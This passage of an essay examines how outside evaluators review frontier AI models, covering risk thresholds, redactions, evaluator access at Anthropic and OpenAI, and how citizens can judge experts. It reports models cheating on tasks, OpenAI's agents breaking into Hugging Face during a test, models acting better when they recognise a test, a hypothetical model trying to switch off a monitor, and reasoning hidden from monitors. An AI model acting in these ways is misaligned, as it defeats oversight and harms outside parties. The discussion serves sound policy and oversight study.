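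The right vote also depends on which options the panel's instructions allow. Suppose B is the benefit of a year's use, and the reviewers could also ask for a month of further tests. If the model is safe, the delay loses about a twelfth of B. Even on Ruth's figures, the delay is worthwhile if the tests would catch a dangerous model one time in six and raise no false alarms. So Ruth would vote for release if the only alternative were a ban, but she should vote for a delay if the rules allow one.

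### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Perhaps Ruth and Daniel should report that p is 0.5% and leave the decision to ministers. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed this division of labour in answer to Rudner. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor could use it on a child, or a vet on a pet monkey. The doctor should demand more certainty that it is safe than the vet, so a scientist who just declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If she gives them both the probability, each can apply the right threshold.

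Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his view doesn't match how real science looks, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

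The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in 2000, arguing that scientists make value-laden choices well before they calculate any probability. In one of her examples, from research on whether dioxins cause cancer, groups of pathologists had examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts doubtful samples as cancerous risks making a chemical look more dangerous than it is, and one who leaves them out risks the opposite. Any probability a statistician later calculates from the totals depends on that choice. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* likewise places this weighing of possible errors "in the very formulation of the evidence".

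AI reviewers have to classify doubtful cases too. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was far longer when cheating counted as success than when it counted as failure. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether the model can do honest work. But a model that completes a difficult task by forbidden means has shown some ability, and that may be the ability a safety reviewer should worry about. METR published both results. If it had published only one, a minister who received a probability based on that result would not have known that METR had made a choice.

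Douglas thinks reviewers may use their values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. Ruth may demand stronger proof of safety because a catastrophe would be terrible, but she may not treat the model's usefulness to hospitals as evidence that it is safe. Philosophers still dispute how much the argument proves, and Dressel examines whether it rules out value-free science even in principle. A panel has the problem either way, because its members have to classify the doubtful results before they can report anything.

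Jeffrey's proposal also needs a probability that deserves some confidence. A clean record of releases can't supply one for risks this small. A figure such as 0.5% would summarise the reviewers' judgement, and equally able reviewers might say 0.05% or 2%.

Some decision theorists would then ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called minimax. Jeffrey thought this was too pessimistic as a general policy, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to hurt us. He allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise but said that nobody had explained when. His complaint is a little weaker for AI, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, whereas testing the ice on a lake doesn't change how thick it is. Even so, minimax would forbid any release that might conceivably end in disaster, however great the benefits. Whether a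 government adopted or rejected the rule, it would be making a political choice about caution.

### Who decides what "very low" means

Panels often give a phrase instead of a number, and people understand such phrases very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official scales also differ. A 0.5% chance is "exceptionally unlikely" on the UN climate panel's scale, while a side effect with the same frequency is "uncommon" in a European medicine leaflet.

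In the reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, the phrase "very low" came from Anthropic, which also wrote the safety policy behind its risk reports and can change that policy. The executive summary of METR's review of automated research and development uses the phrase without giving a probability or comparing the harm of a catastrophe with the loss of the model's benefits. A citizen who trusts METR completely still can't tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million. A "very low" risk also isn't necessarily low enough, since Ruth and Daniel might both use those words for 0.5% and disagree about whether to accept it.

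Other dangerous industries have published their thresholds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out what level of risk it considered tolerable in 1988, after a long public inquiry into a new nuclear power station, Sizewell B, and revised the document in 1992. It set the limit for any member of the public at a one in 10,000 chance of death per year from a large industrial plant, and considered one in a million broadly acceptable. Someone living near the station could object to those numbers without knowing any reactor physics.

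A similar limit for AI would be harder to apply, because nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably. But parliament could also tell the reviewers how to treat doubt. For example, it could require them to count a result as evidence of danger when they can't decide between two reasonable readings, or to assume that a model has an ability if the model has shown that ability by cheating. The reviewers would still need skill to apply these rules, but elected representatives would already have decided which kind of mistake the country preferred.

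### Advice that shows its choices

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that scientists can give politicians only the facts. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she argues that the questions, methods and standards scientists choose shape what they find and what they never look for. She wants advisers to disclose their assumptions, uncertainties and disagreements so that people without their training can contest those choices. She has also proposed a science court in which citizens would do this.

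Such a report by the seven might put the chance of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 1%, and explain that most of the gap depends on how they counted cheating. It could add that at 0.1%, release makes sense for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be less than 999 times as bad as losing the benefits, and that at 1% the figure drops to 99. Most citizens can't check the probabilities, but they can argue about the ratio and ask their representatives which one the government is using.

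Such candour carries risks. Tobacco companies used real scientific uncertainty about smoking to delay regulation for years, and an AI company could do the same with a wide range of probabilities. Reviewers might also add so many qualifications that nobody could blame them for a mistake. A loss of public trust seems a smaller risk. In experiments published in 2020 by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, people who saw a numerical range instead of a single figure trusted the number and its source only slightly less, while vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. The experiments covered topics such as unemployment and migration, so people might react differently to a range for the chance of a catastrophe.

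Disclosing a choice doesn't determine who should make it. If the seven reviewers disclose that they used Ruth's ratio, the public can see that they set the country's tolerance for risk, but they have still set it. Parliament would have to choose the ratio or the threshold, perhaps after a citizens' assembly had recommended one.

### Harms that the panel never weighs

A threshold can be wrong if it leaves out some harms. Suppose the model would bring the benefits Ruth expects, but fraud, lost jobs and compulsive use, none of which counts as a catastrophe, would cancel nine-tenths of them. The net benefit is then a tenth of what she assumed, so a catastrophe is about 1,000 times as bad as losing it. At a 0.5% probability of catastrophe, she should oppose the release. If her panel may consider only catastrophes, she will never make this correction.

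Panels with a narrow remit should therefore not decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its harms. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers compare a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk. Unless they first subtracted everyday harms from the benefits, they would count all of the model's benefits but only its catastrophic harms. A panel that reported only the catastrophic risk would avoid this error, as long as whoever made the decision also heard about the other harms.

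Reviewers can miss dangers even when their remit is narrow. Anthropic's argument about automated research focused on whether a model could fully automate the work. METR objected that AI might substantially speed up AI research before that point, which could also contribute to a catastrophe.

There are good reasons to keep a panel specialised. Seven experts on sabotage would probably judge hiring discrimination badly, and a panel that had to examine every harm might not examine any of them well. But specialists shouldn't be the only people who decide which harms need examining. Christiano gives ordinary citizens a part in that decision because their experience can reveal problems that expert theories have missed. People wrongly refused loans by a faulty system may know about the fault long before any reviewer has a test for it.

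### Two conditions, both necessary

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the plan has "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 70,000 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from both left and right.

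The Statement sets two separate conditions, and meeting one doesn't make up for failing the other. Scientists might agree that superintelligence was controllable while most people still didn't want machines to do nearly all human work. More evidence of safety wouldn't address that objection. Or the public might be eager for the cures that companies promised while most scientists thought the system uncontrollable, and public support wouldn't make it any safer. A government that releases a model because a panel has called it safe has checked only one of the two conditions.

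Even the scientific condition is only partly scientific. Ruth and Daniel agree about the evidence, but they would disagree about whether a 0.5% chance of catastrophe counts as "safely". The Statement also doesn't specify who counts as a scientist or how many dissenters a broad consensus can include. If a handful is too many, a small minority can keep the ban in place indefinitely, but if a simple majority of working AI researchers is enough, the companies' own employees might decide whether the condition is met.

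"Buy-in" sounds more like acceptance than authorisation. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. No poll authorises anyone to act, whether this one or a later one showing enthusiasm for superintelligence.

The Statement concerns a single momentous step, and a country can't hold a national debate about every new version of a chatbot. For ordinary releases, a legislature could meet the public condition in advance by passing a law that defines which harms count, how much risk is tolerable and how reviewers should treat doubt. The panel would then report on each model under that law. If a model posed a danger or had a potential benefit that the law didn't cover, the decision would go back to the legislature.

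The law would also have to say what happens when the reviewers can't agree. Under the Statement, the ban continues until both conditions hold, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence. Most countries now let a company release a model unless somebody has the power to stop it. If the seven reviewers split between Ruth's view and Daniel's, the Statement's rule would keep the model off the market, while the rule in most countries would allow its release.

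## What a panel can see and what it may publish

Parliament can limit how much risk an AI model may pose, but the seven reviewers can't apply the limit without evidence, and the developer holds nearly all of it. When citizens complain that they can't see this evidence, AI companies now answer that a trusted third party will examine it on the public's behalf and publish its conclusions, with reasons.

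*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to account publicly for its decisions without publishing information that could help attackers or competitors. The company gives outside evaluators deep access to that information and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Its stated aim is to bring the evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. Everyone else would still understand less than the evaluators, who can narrow that gap only through what they publish.

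### From private files to a public report

METR has followed this procedure with Anthropic several times. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR listed the kinds of evidence behind the company's claims, including capability tests, the behaviour of models already in use, and experiments on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received Anthropic's whole report, including the passages the public never saw. When it assessed Anthropic's case on automated research, METR also had a draft of the company's internal review of its own report. Without such a draft, an outsider may never learn what the company's own staff thought of the argument.

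Reviewers then ask questions, in writing or in interviews. METR used a questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and OpenAI later updated its answers on the key claims for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR limited the report to the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026, so readers know it excludes models and safeguards that the four companies introduced afterwards.

Next the reviewers write a draft, and the company can ask for redactions. Anthropic also redacts its own risk reports before publishing them, and METR judges those cuts too. In the Opus 4.6 review, it used four criteria, including how much Anthropic had cut and whether METR agreed with the public reasons for the cuts.

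The reviewers also write a redaction statement saying whether withheld material mattered to the conclusions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

The published review should also explain how the reviewers worked. METR (2026) issued two versions of its Opus 4.6 review, each with an appendix on the process and on the differences between the versions. METR also tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

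All this assumes a fairly honest developer. METR acknowledged after the 2025 review that its practices would not withstand a company that tried to game them.

### Who can stop a report

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers had no way to find out whether the staff had asked for changes.

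In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier reviews said companies and reviewers kept clashing because information that a company considers vital intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. Another source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR's own proposal, published on October 14, asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

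The next day Anthropic announced three tiers of access:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute these in public.
- In the third, they have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

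So far METR is the only organisation Anthropic has placed in the third tier. Its six staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

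The ban on vetoes matters more than the limits on redaction. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, of which six are favourable, and blocks three of the four unfavourable ones. Readers then see six favourable reviews out of seven, or 86% instead of 60%, even though every review they see is accurate. They can't correct for the blocked reviews because nobody announces them. If the company can only redact, all ten conclusions still appear.

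Anthropic's first tier does not solve this problem. SecureBio, for example, needs approval to publish its review of biological risks. A careless sentence could do more harm in biology than in any other subject, so some check before publication makes sense. But a government specialist in biological weapons could do that check and would have no financial interest in the verdict.

Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret even from METR, which could affect METR's findings. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less, and METR would have to infer why from the model's behaviour.

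### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators at his company would also have "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced its first agreements, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations have different tasks and terms.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
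| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; may publish results only on released models |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still open |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings |

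Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

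Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI will read it in advance and can request redactions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, including anything Transluce learns about unreleased models. The public won't receive the findings about unreleased models, although a model can do damage inside the company before its release.

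Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. As thezvi quotes the terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Under its own older rules, Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical.

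Critics think the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI's reply is partly fair, since Anthropic also said in September that nobody had set standards for evaluators' access or reporting, but OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to give the access Altman had promised.

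### Six people and a whole company

Access is of little use to reviewers who don't have time to use it. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell says large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* also quotes John Strand, the owner of another security firm, who called the arrangement exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

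What a small panel can find depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a company has 10,000 internal incident records and a panel of six has time to read 500, chosen at random. If 100 of the records show the same fault, the panel has a more than 99% chance of seeing it. If only five do, the panel will miss all five about 77% of the time. A small panel can therefore say a good deal about a company's ordinary habits, but much less about a single episode that might have ended in disaster.

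Reviewers can also use AI to read more. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating the agents' behaviour. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A citizen who trusts such a report is therefore relying partly on AI analysis that the reviewers themselves couldn't fully check.

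A better way to find the five bad records is to ask someone who knows where they are. Von Arx says that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. An engineer who remembers something odd happening one night in March can save the team weeks of reading, if she is free to talk to them.

### When employees talk to reviewers

Apollo may have substantive conversations only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before the conversation goes further. An employee therefore can't tell Apollo about a problem without OpenAI learning that she wants to talk.

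Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a model once tried to switch off a monitor, and OpenAI declines to attest to this. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's claim unless it finds independent evidence.

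The rule has a sensible purpose, since people misremember things and pass on rumours, and a formal statement from the company is stronger evidence than a remark over lunch. A company that attests to something false also risks its reputation. But OpenAI controls the attestation and most of the records Apollo would need to confirm the engineer's account without it. Readers who learn of a refusal can't tell whether the engineer was confused or had described a serious incident.

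A dispute at OpenAI has made this rule more controversial. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The three have since criticised the November pilot as a retreat from Altman's promise, and say its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why this was happening, since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

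Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch has a stake in the question because he works to help AI whistleblowers speak out. OpenAI is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and no company would open its files to reviewers if its staff could share anything they liked. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and what rules they had accepted.

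Thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from speaking to reviewers. The effect would be much the same either way, since an engineer who can't tell what help is permitted will probably say less than the rules allow. METR's proposal for private interviews would protect her better, and so would a law that let employees tell an authorised reviewer anything relevant to safety. The reviewer, who is already bound to secrecy, could then work out which parts were true and which could go into the report.

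### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is speeding up its own research was a hard test of redaction statements. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

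They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index that combines many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, came from using AI in research.

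The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much less reassuring than the one in the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

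METR's milder statements about other reviews are more credible because it was willing to publish this. If every report included the same statement that the redactions were unimportant, readers would have good reason to ignore it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He may be right, but both reasons apply to the same details, and Anthropic would want to keep those from competitors even if the safety reason were weak.

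The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers will assume the worst of a seller who could prove the quality of his goods but doesn't, which gives sellers of anything better than the worst a reason to disclose. This reasoning holds only if honest sellers have no other motive for silence. An AI company with excellent safety and valuable secrets would redact much of the same evidence as a company with poor safety, so readers can't safely assume that redactions hide poor safety.

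Reviewers could separate the two motives by stating, for each important redaction, whether they agree that publication would be dangerous, see only a commercial reason, or see no good reason. METR already assessed whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons in its Opus 4.6 review, so this would be a small extension of what it does.

Access to the private material also allowed METR to catch a misleading impression that no outsider could have noticed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the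 private report's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its own best estimate, and the company may not have meant to mislead anyone. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean that a factor of two was some way off. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without a reviewer who had read both versions, the public would have had only Anthropic's description.

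### O'Neill on disclosure and communication

A report can be public and still leave people unable to judge it. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that institutions were disclosing more, but trust in them didn't seem to grow. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that large amounts of unsorted information can make deception harder to spot.

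She developed the point in a 2006 essay on transparency and the ethics of communication. An institution can meet a demand for transparency by making documents public without communicating anything, because communication needs an audience that can follow and assess the material. By that standard, publishing all of METR's statistics would do little for a citizen who doesn't know why one analysis gives 1.1 and another 2.9.

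She can follow other parts of these reports. She doesn't need training in statistics to understand that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, that OpenAI chose which employees Apollo could interview, or that Transluce may not publish results on unreleased models. She can respond sensibly by trusting the verdict less or asking her representative why companies may set such terms. On O'Neill's view, a panel's description of its own working conditions may be more useful to the public than another hundred pages of test results.

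The description has to appear in a form that lets people compare reviews. Transluce will report its conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), proposes reporting principles for all kinds of evaluators, from AI developers to independent researchers, while accepting that their disclosure practices will vary. If the seven reviewers used a common form, a journalist could notice that they had interviewed twenty employees last year and three this year, even without understanding what the employees said.

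But O'Neill wanted people to be able to assess what they read as well as understand it, and nobody outside can assess a statement that certain redactions didn't matter.

### Nguyen on the cost of public reasons

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes O'Neill's criticism further in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. O'Neill had warned that people who must explain themselves in public may hide their real reasons and invent more presentable ones. Nguyen fears that experts will start basing their decisions on the presentable reasons. Much expert judgement depends on skills and experience that outsiders don't share. If experts may act only on reasons that outsiders can understand, they will have to ignore part of what they know.

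Nguyen's examples include charities. Donors easily understand what share of a charity's money goes straight to the people it serves, so rating organisations used to weigh that figure heavily. But a charity may help more people if it spends money on trained staff and decent computers. One that tries to look good to donors may cut this spending and do its work less well.

The seven reviewers could face the same pressure. Suppose one of them has read thousands of answers from a model and feels that it behaves a little too well whenever a task looks like a test. She can't turn this into a number, and most readers would find it a poor reason to delay a popular product. If the panel must defend every conclusion with a figure that a newspaper can print, she may keep quiet, and the panel will rely on results from a test that the model may have recognised as a test.

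Companies' rules on publication can distort a review in a similar way. Apollo can't publish an employee's story without attestation or independent proof, and Transluce can't publish results on unreleased models. Reviewers who want to produce a strong public report will be tempted to focus on documented events and released models, even if they suspect the greater danger lies elsewhere. Transluce is partly protected against this because its full findings go to the board's committee, including those it can't publish.

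Nguyen wants to keep transparency because it exposes corruption and bias, which people who depend on experts are vulnerable to. He thinks we need trust and transparency but can't have as much as we want of both. Transparency seems especially important in AI review because the companies choose the reviewers and control what they see.

To reduce the conflict, the panel should always disclose who paid its members, what access they had and what the company cut, but it should be free to rely on judgement in its verdict as long as it says so. METR did this when it called its 80% figure a guess and gave a wide range for the overall acceleration. The suspicious reviewer could likewise write that the model's good behaviour worries her, that she can't prove anything, and that two colleagues disagree.

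### One obstacle out of three

Citizens can't check an AI review because it is technically difficult, secret and expensive to repeat. Giving a third party access mainly addresses the secrecy, and only for that party. METR could see that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to two than its public wording suggested, and could say so publicly. Even an expert could not have done this without access.

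Third-party access doesn't make a review easier for others to repeat. Having several outside teams at OpenAI doesn't help much, because each is studying something different. If Apollo makes a mistake about covert misbehaviour, Transluce probably won't find it, because Transluce is examining the quality of alignment tests.

Even without redactions, the evidence would be hard to interpret, including for the reviewers. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Restoring the deleted passages would mainly help independent experts, who could then tell the public whether METR's interpretation was reasonable.

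No such second opinion is currently available. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied for the company on December 4. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, so its elected members had only the same redacted text as the public.

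## How non-experts can judge experts they cannot follow

Liam Byrne's committee can't check METR's work on Anthropic, but its members can ask whether METR deserves their trust. Hardwig thought people could rationally rely on experts they didn't understand, though he later called such trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a novice who knows nothing about a subject may still have good evidence about the people who study it. He lists five kinds:

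- the arguments that rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
- the number of other experts who agree with each of them
- other experts' opinions of their competence, including degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, uses a similar list to argue that a policy based on difficult science can still be democratically legitimate if citizens can tell which scientists to trust. Citizens need to judge scientists' expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility" (a willingness to answer other experts' evidence and objections). They also need to know whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson thinks anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can do this for climate change, but it is harder for AI review.

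### Credentials and interests

Anderson ranks expertise on a scale of eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. The upper levels are for scientists who publish regularly in peer-reviewed journals, whose results other researchers build on, and who win major prizes or seats in a national academy. Most climate scientists are easy to place on this scale, but AI reviewers fit it badly because evaluators publish much of their work on their own websites, and a person can be excellent at breaking safeguards without a doctorate or a journal article. Anderson also counts it as a bad sign when people publicise their ideas before putting them to other experts. That would cast suspicion on much of what AI companies and their evaluators publish, regardless of its quality.

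Goldman treats a degree or licence as a kind of testimony, since it shows that other experts judged the holder competent. The FRONTIER Act would have the US government license verifiers. For now, the nearest thing to a licence is an AI company's decision to give a reviewer access. Anthropic's staff probably know which evaluators are skilled, but they also have a stake in which ones they invite.

Outsiders can judge experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored analyses of their better drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. Even so, a favourable conclusion is weaker evidence when it comes from a source that almost never reaches an unfavourable one.

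A citizen can already find out that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and that Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. But she would struggle to learn about individual reviewers' job offers, investments or friendships, because no public register lists them.

She may also make poor use of what she learns, since disclosing a conflict of interest helps only people who know how much to discount the advice. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. They suggested about $20 on average when they kept this secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt the volunteers had been warned. The volunteers who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough,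 and guessed higher than those who knew nothing about the conflict.

Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for money may come to overstate their evidence. If every AI evaluator relied on donors who feared catastrophe, comparing evaluators wouldn't expose any bias they shared.

### Arguments and replies

A novice can sometimes see who is winning an argument without understanding it. Goldman's example is a dispute in which one expert answers everything the other offers, and the other never manages a reply. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution claims that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists six fossil animals that lead, step by step, from a four-legged land mammal towards modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows no palaeontology can still notice that the denier hasn't answered.

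Citizens can apply this test to AI companies. METR complained that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anyone can check Anthropic's next report to see whether the company fixed this, defended it or ignored it. But citizens can't apply the test when the reply is private, as it was when Anthropic persuaded METR to downgrade an objection to the Opus 4.6 report.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can learn much from arguments even when everything is public. An industry's paid advocate can learn the standard objections and answer them smoothly, and may well seem more convincing than a real expert who debates badly. Goldman concedes that speed and polish are weak signs of knowledge.

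Experiments support Levy's worry about performance. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying, usually without any special training or evidence. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a 1996 study by Joel Cooper and colleagues, mock jurors watched a scientist testify about whether a chemical had made a man ill. Impressive credentials made the scientist more persuasive when he used complex language, but made little difference to the verdict when he used plain language. People seem to fall back on credentials when they can't follow the content, and credentials are a poor guide to which AI reviewers to trust.

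When experts debate in writing, they at least gain no advantage from speaking confidently. A panel could keep a public list of every serious objection to its verdicts, with its replies and the dates of both.

### When all seven agree

Goldman's warning against simply counting experts applies even if all seven reviewers agree. A guru whose thousand followers believe whatever he believes is no more credible than a guru with none, even though each follower is as reliable as he is. A follower who agrees only some of the time also adds no credibility if she is as likely to agree with his mistakes as with his correct beliefs.

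He puts this in terms of probability. Suppose expert X already accepts a claim. The extra evidence from a second expert, Y, depends on this ratio:

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

If the ratio is 1, Y's agreement adds no evidence to X's opinion. Y can raise the ratio by running her own tests or by looking for objections to X's reasons that he missed.

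Real reviewers fall somewhere between clones and strangers, and a standard statistical formula shows how much the overlap costs. For n reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r, the effective number of independent reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between any two reviewers' errors is 0.5, the seven reviewers count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent ones. The formula assumes that the panel averages the reviewers' numerical estimates, that all seven are equally reliable and right on average, and that r is the same for every pair. At r = 0.5, even a thousand reviewers would count as slightly less than two.

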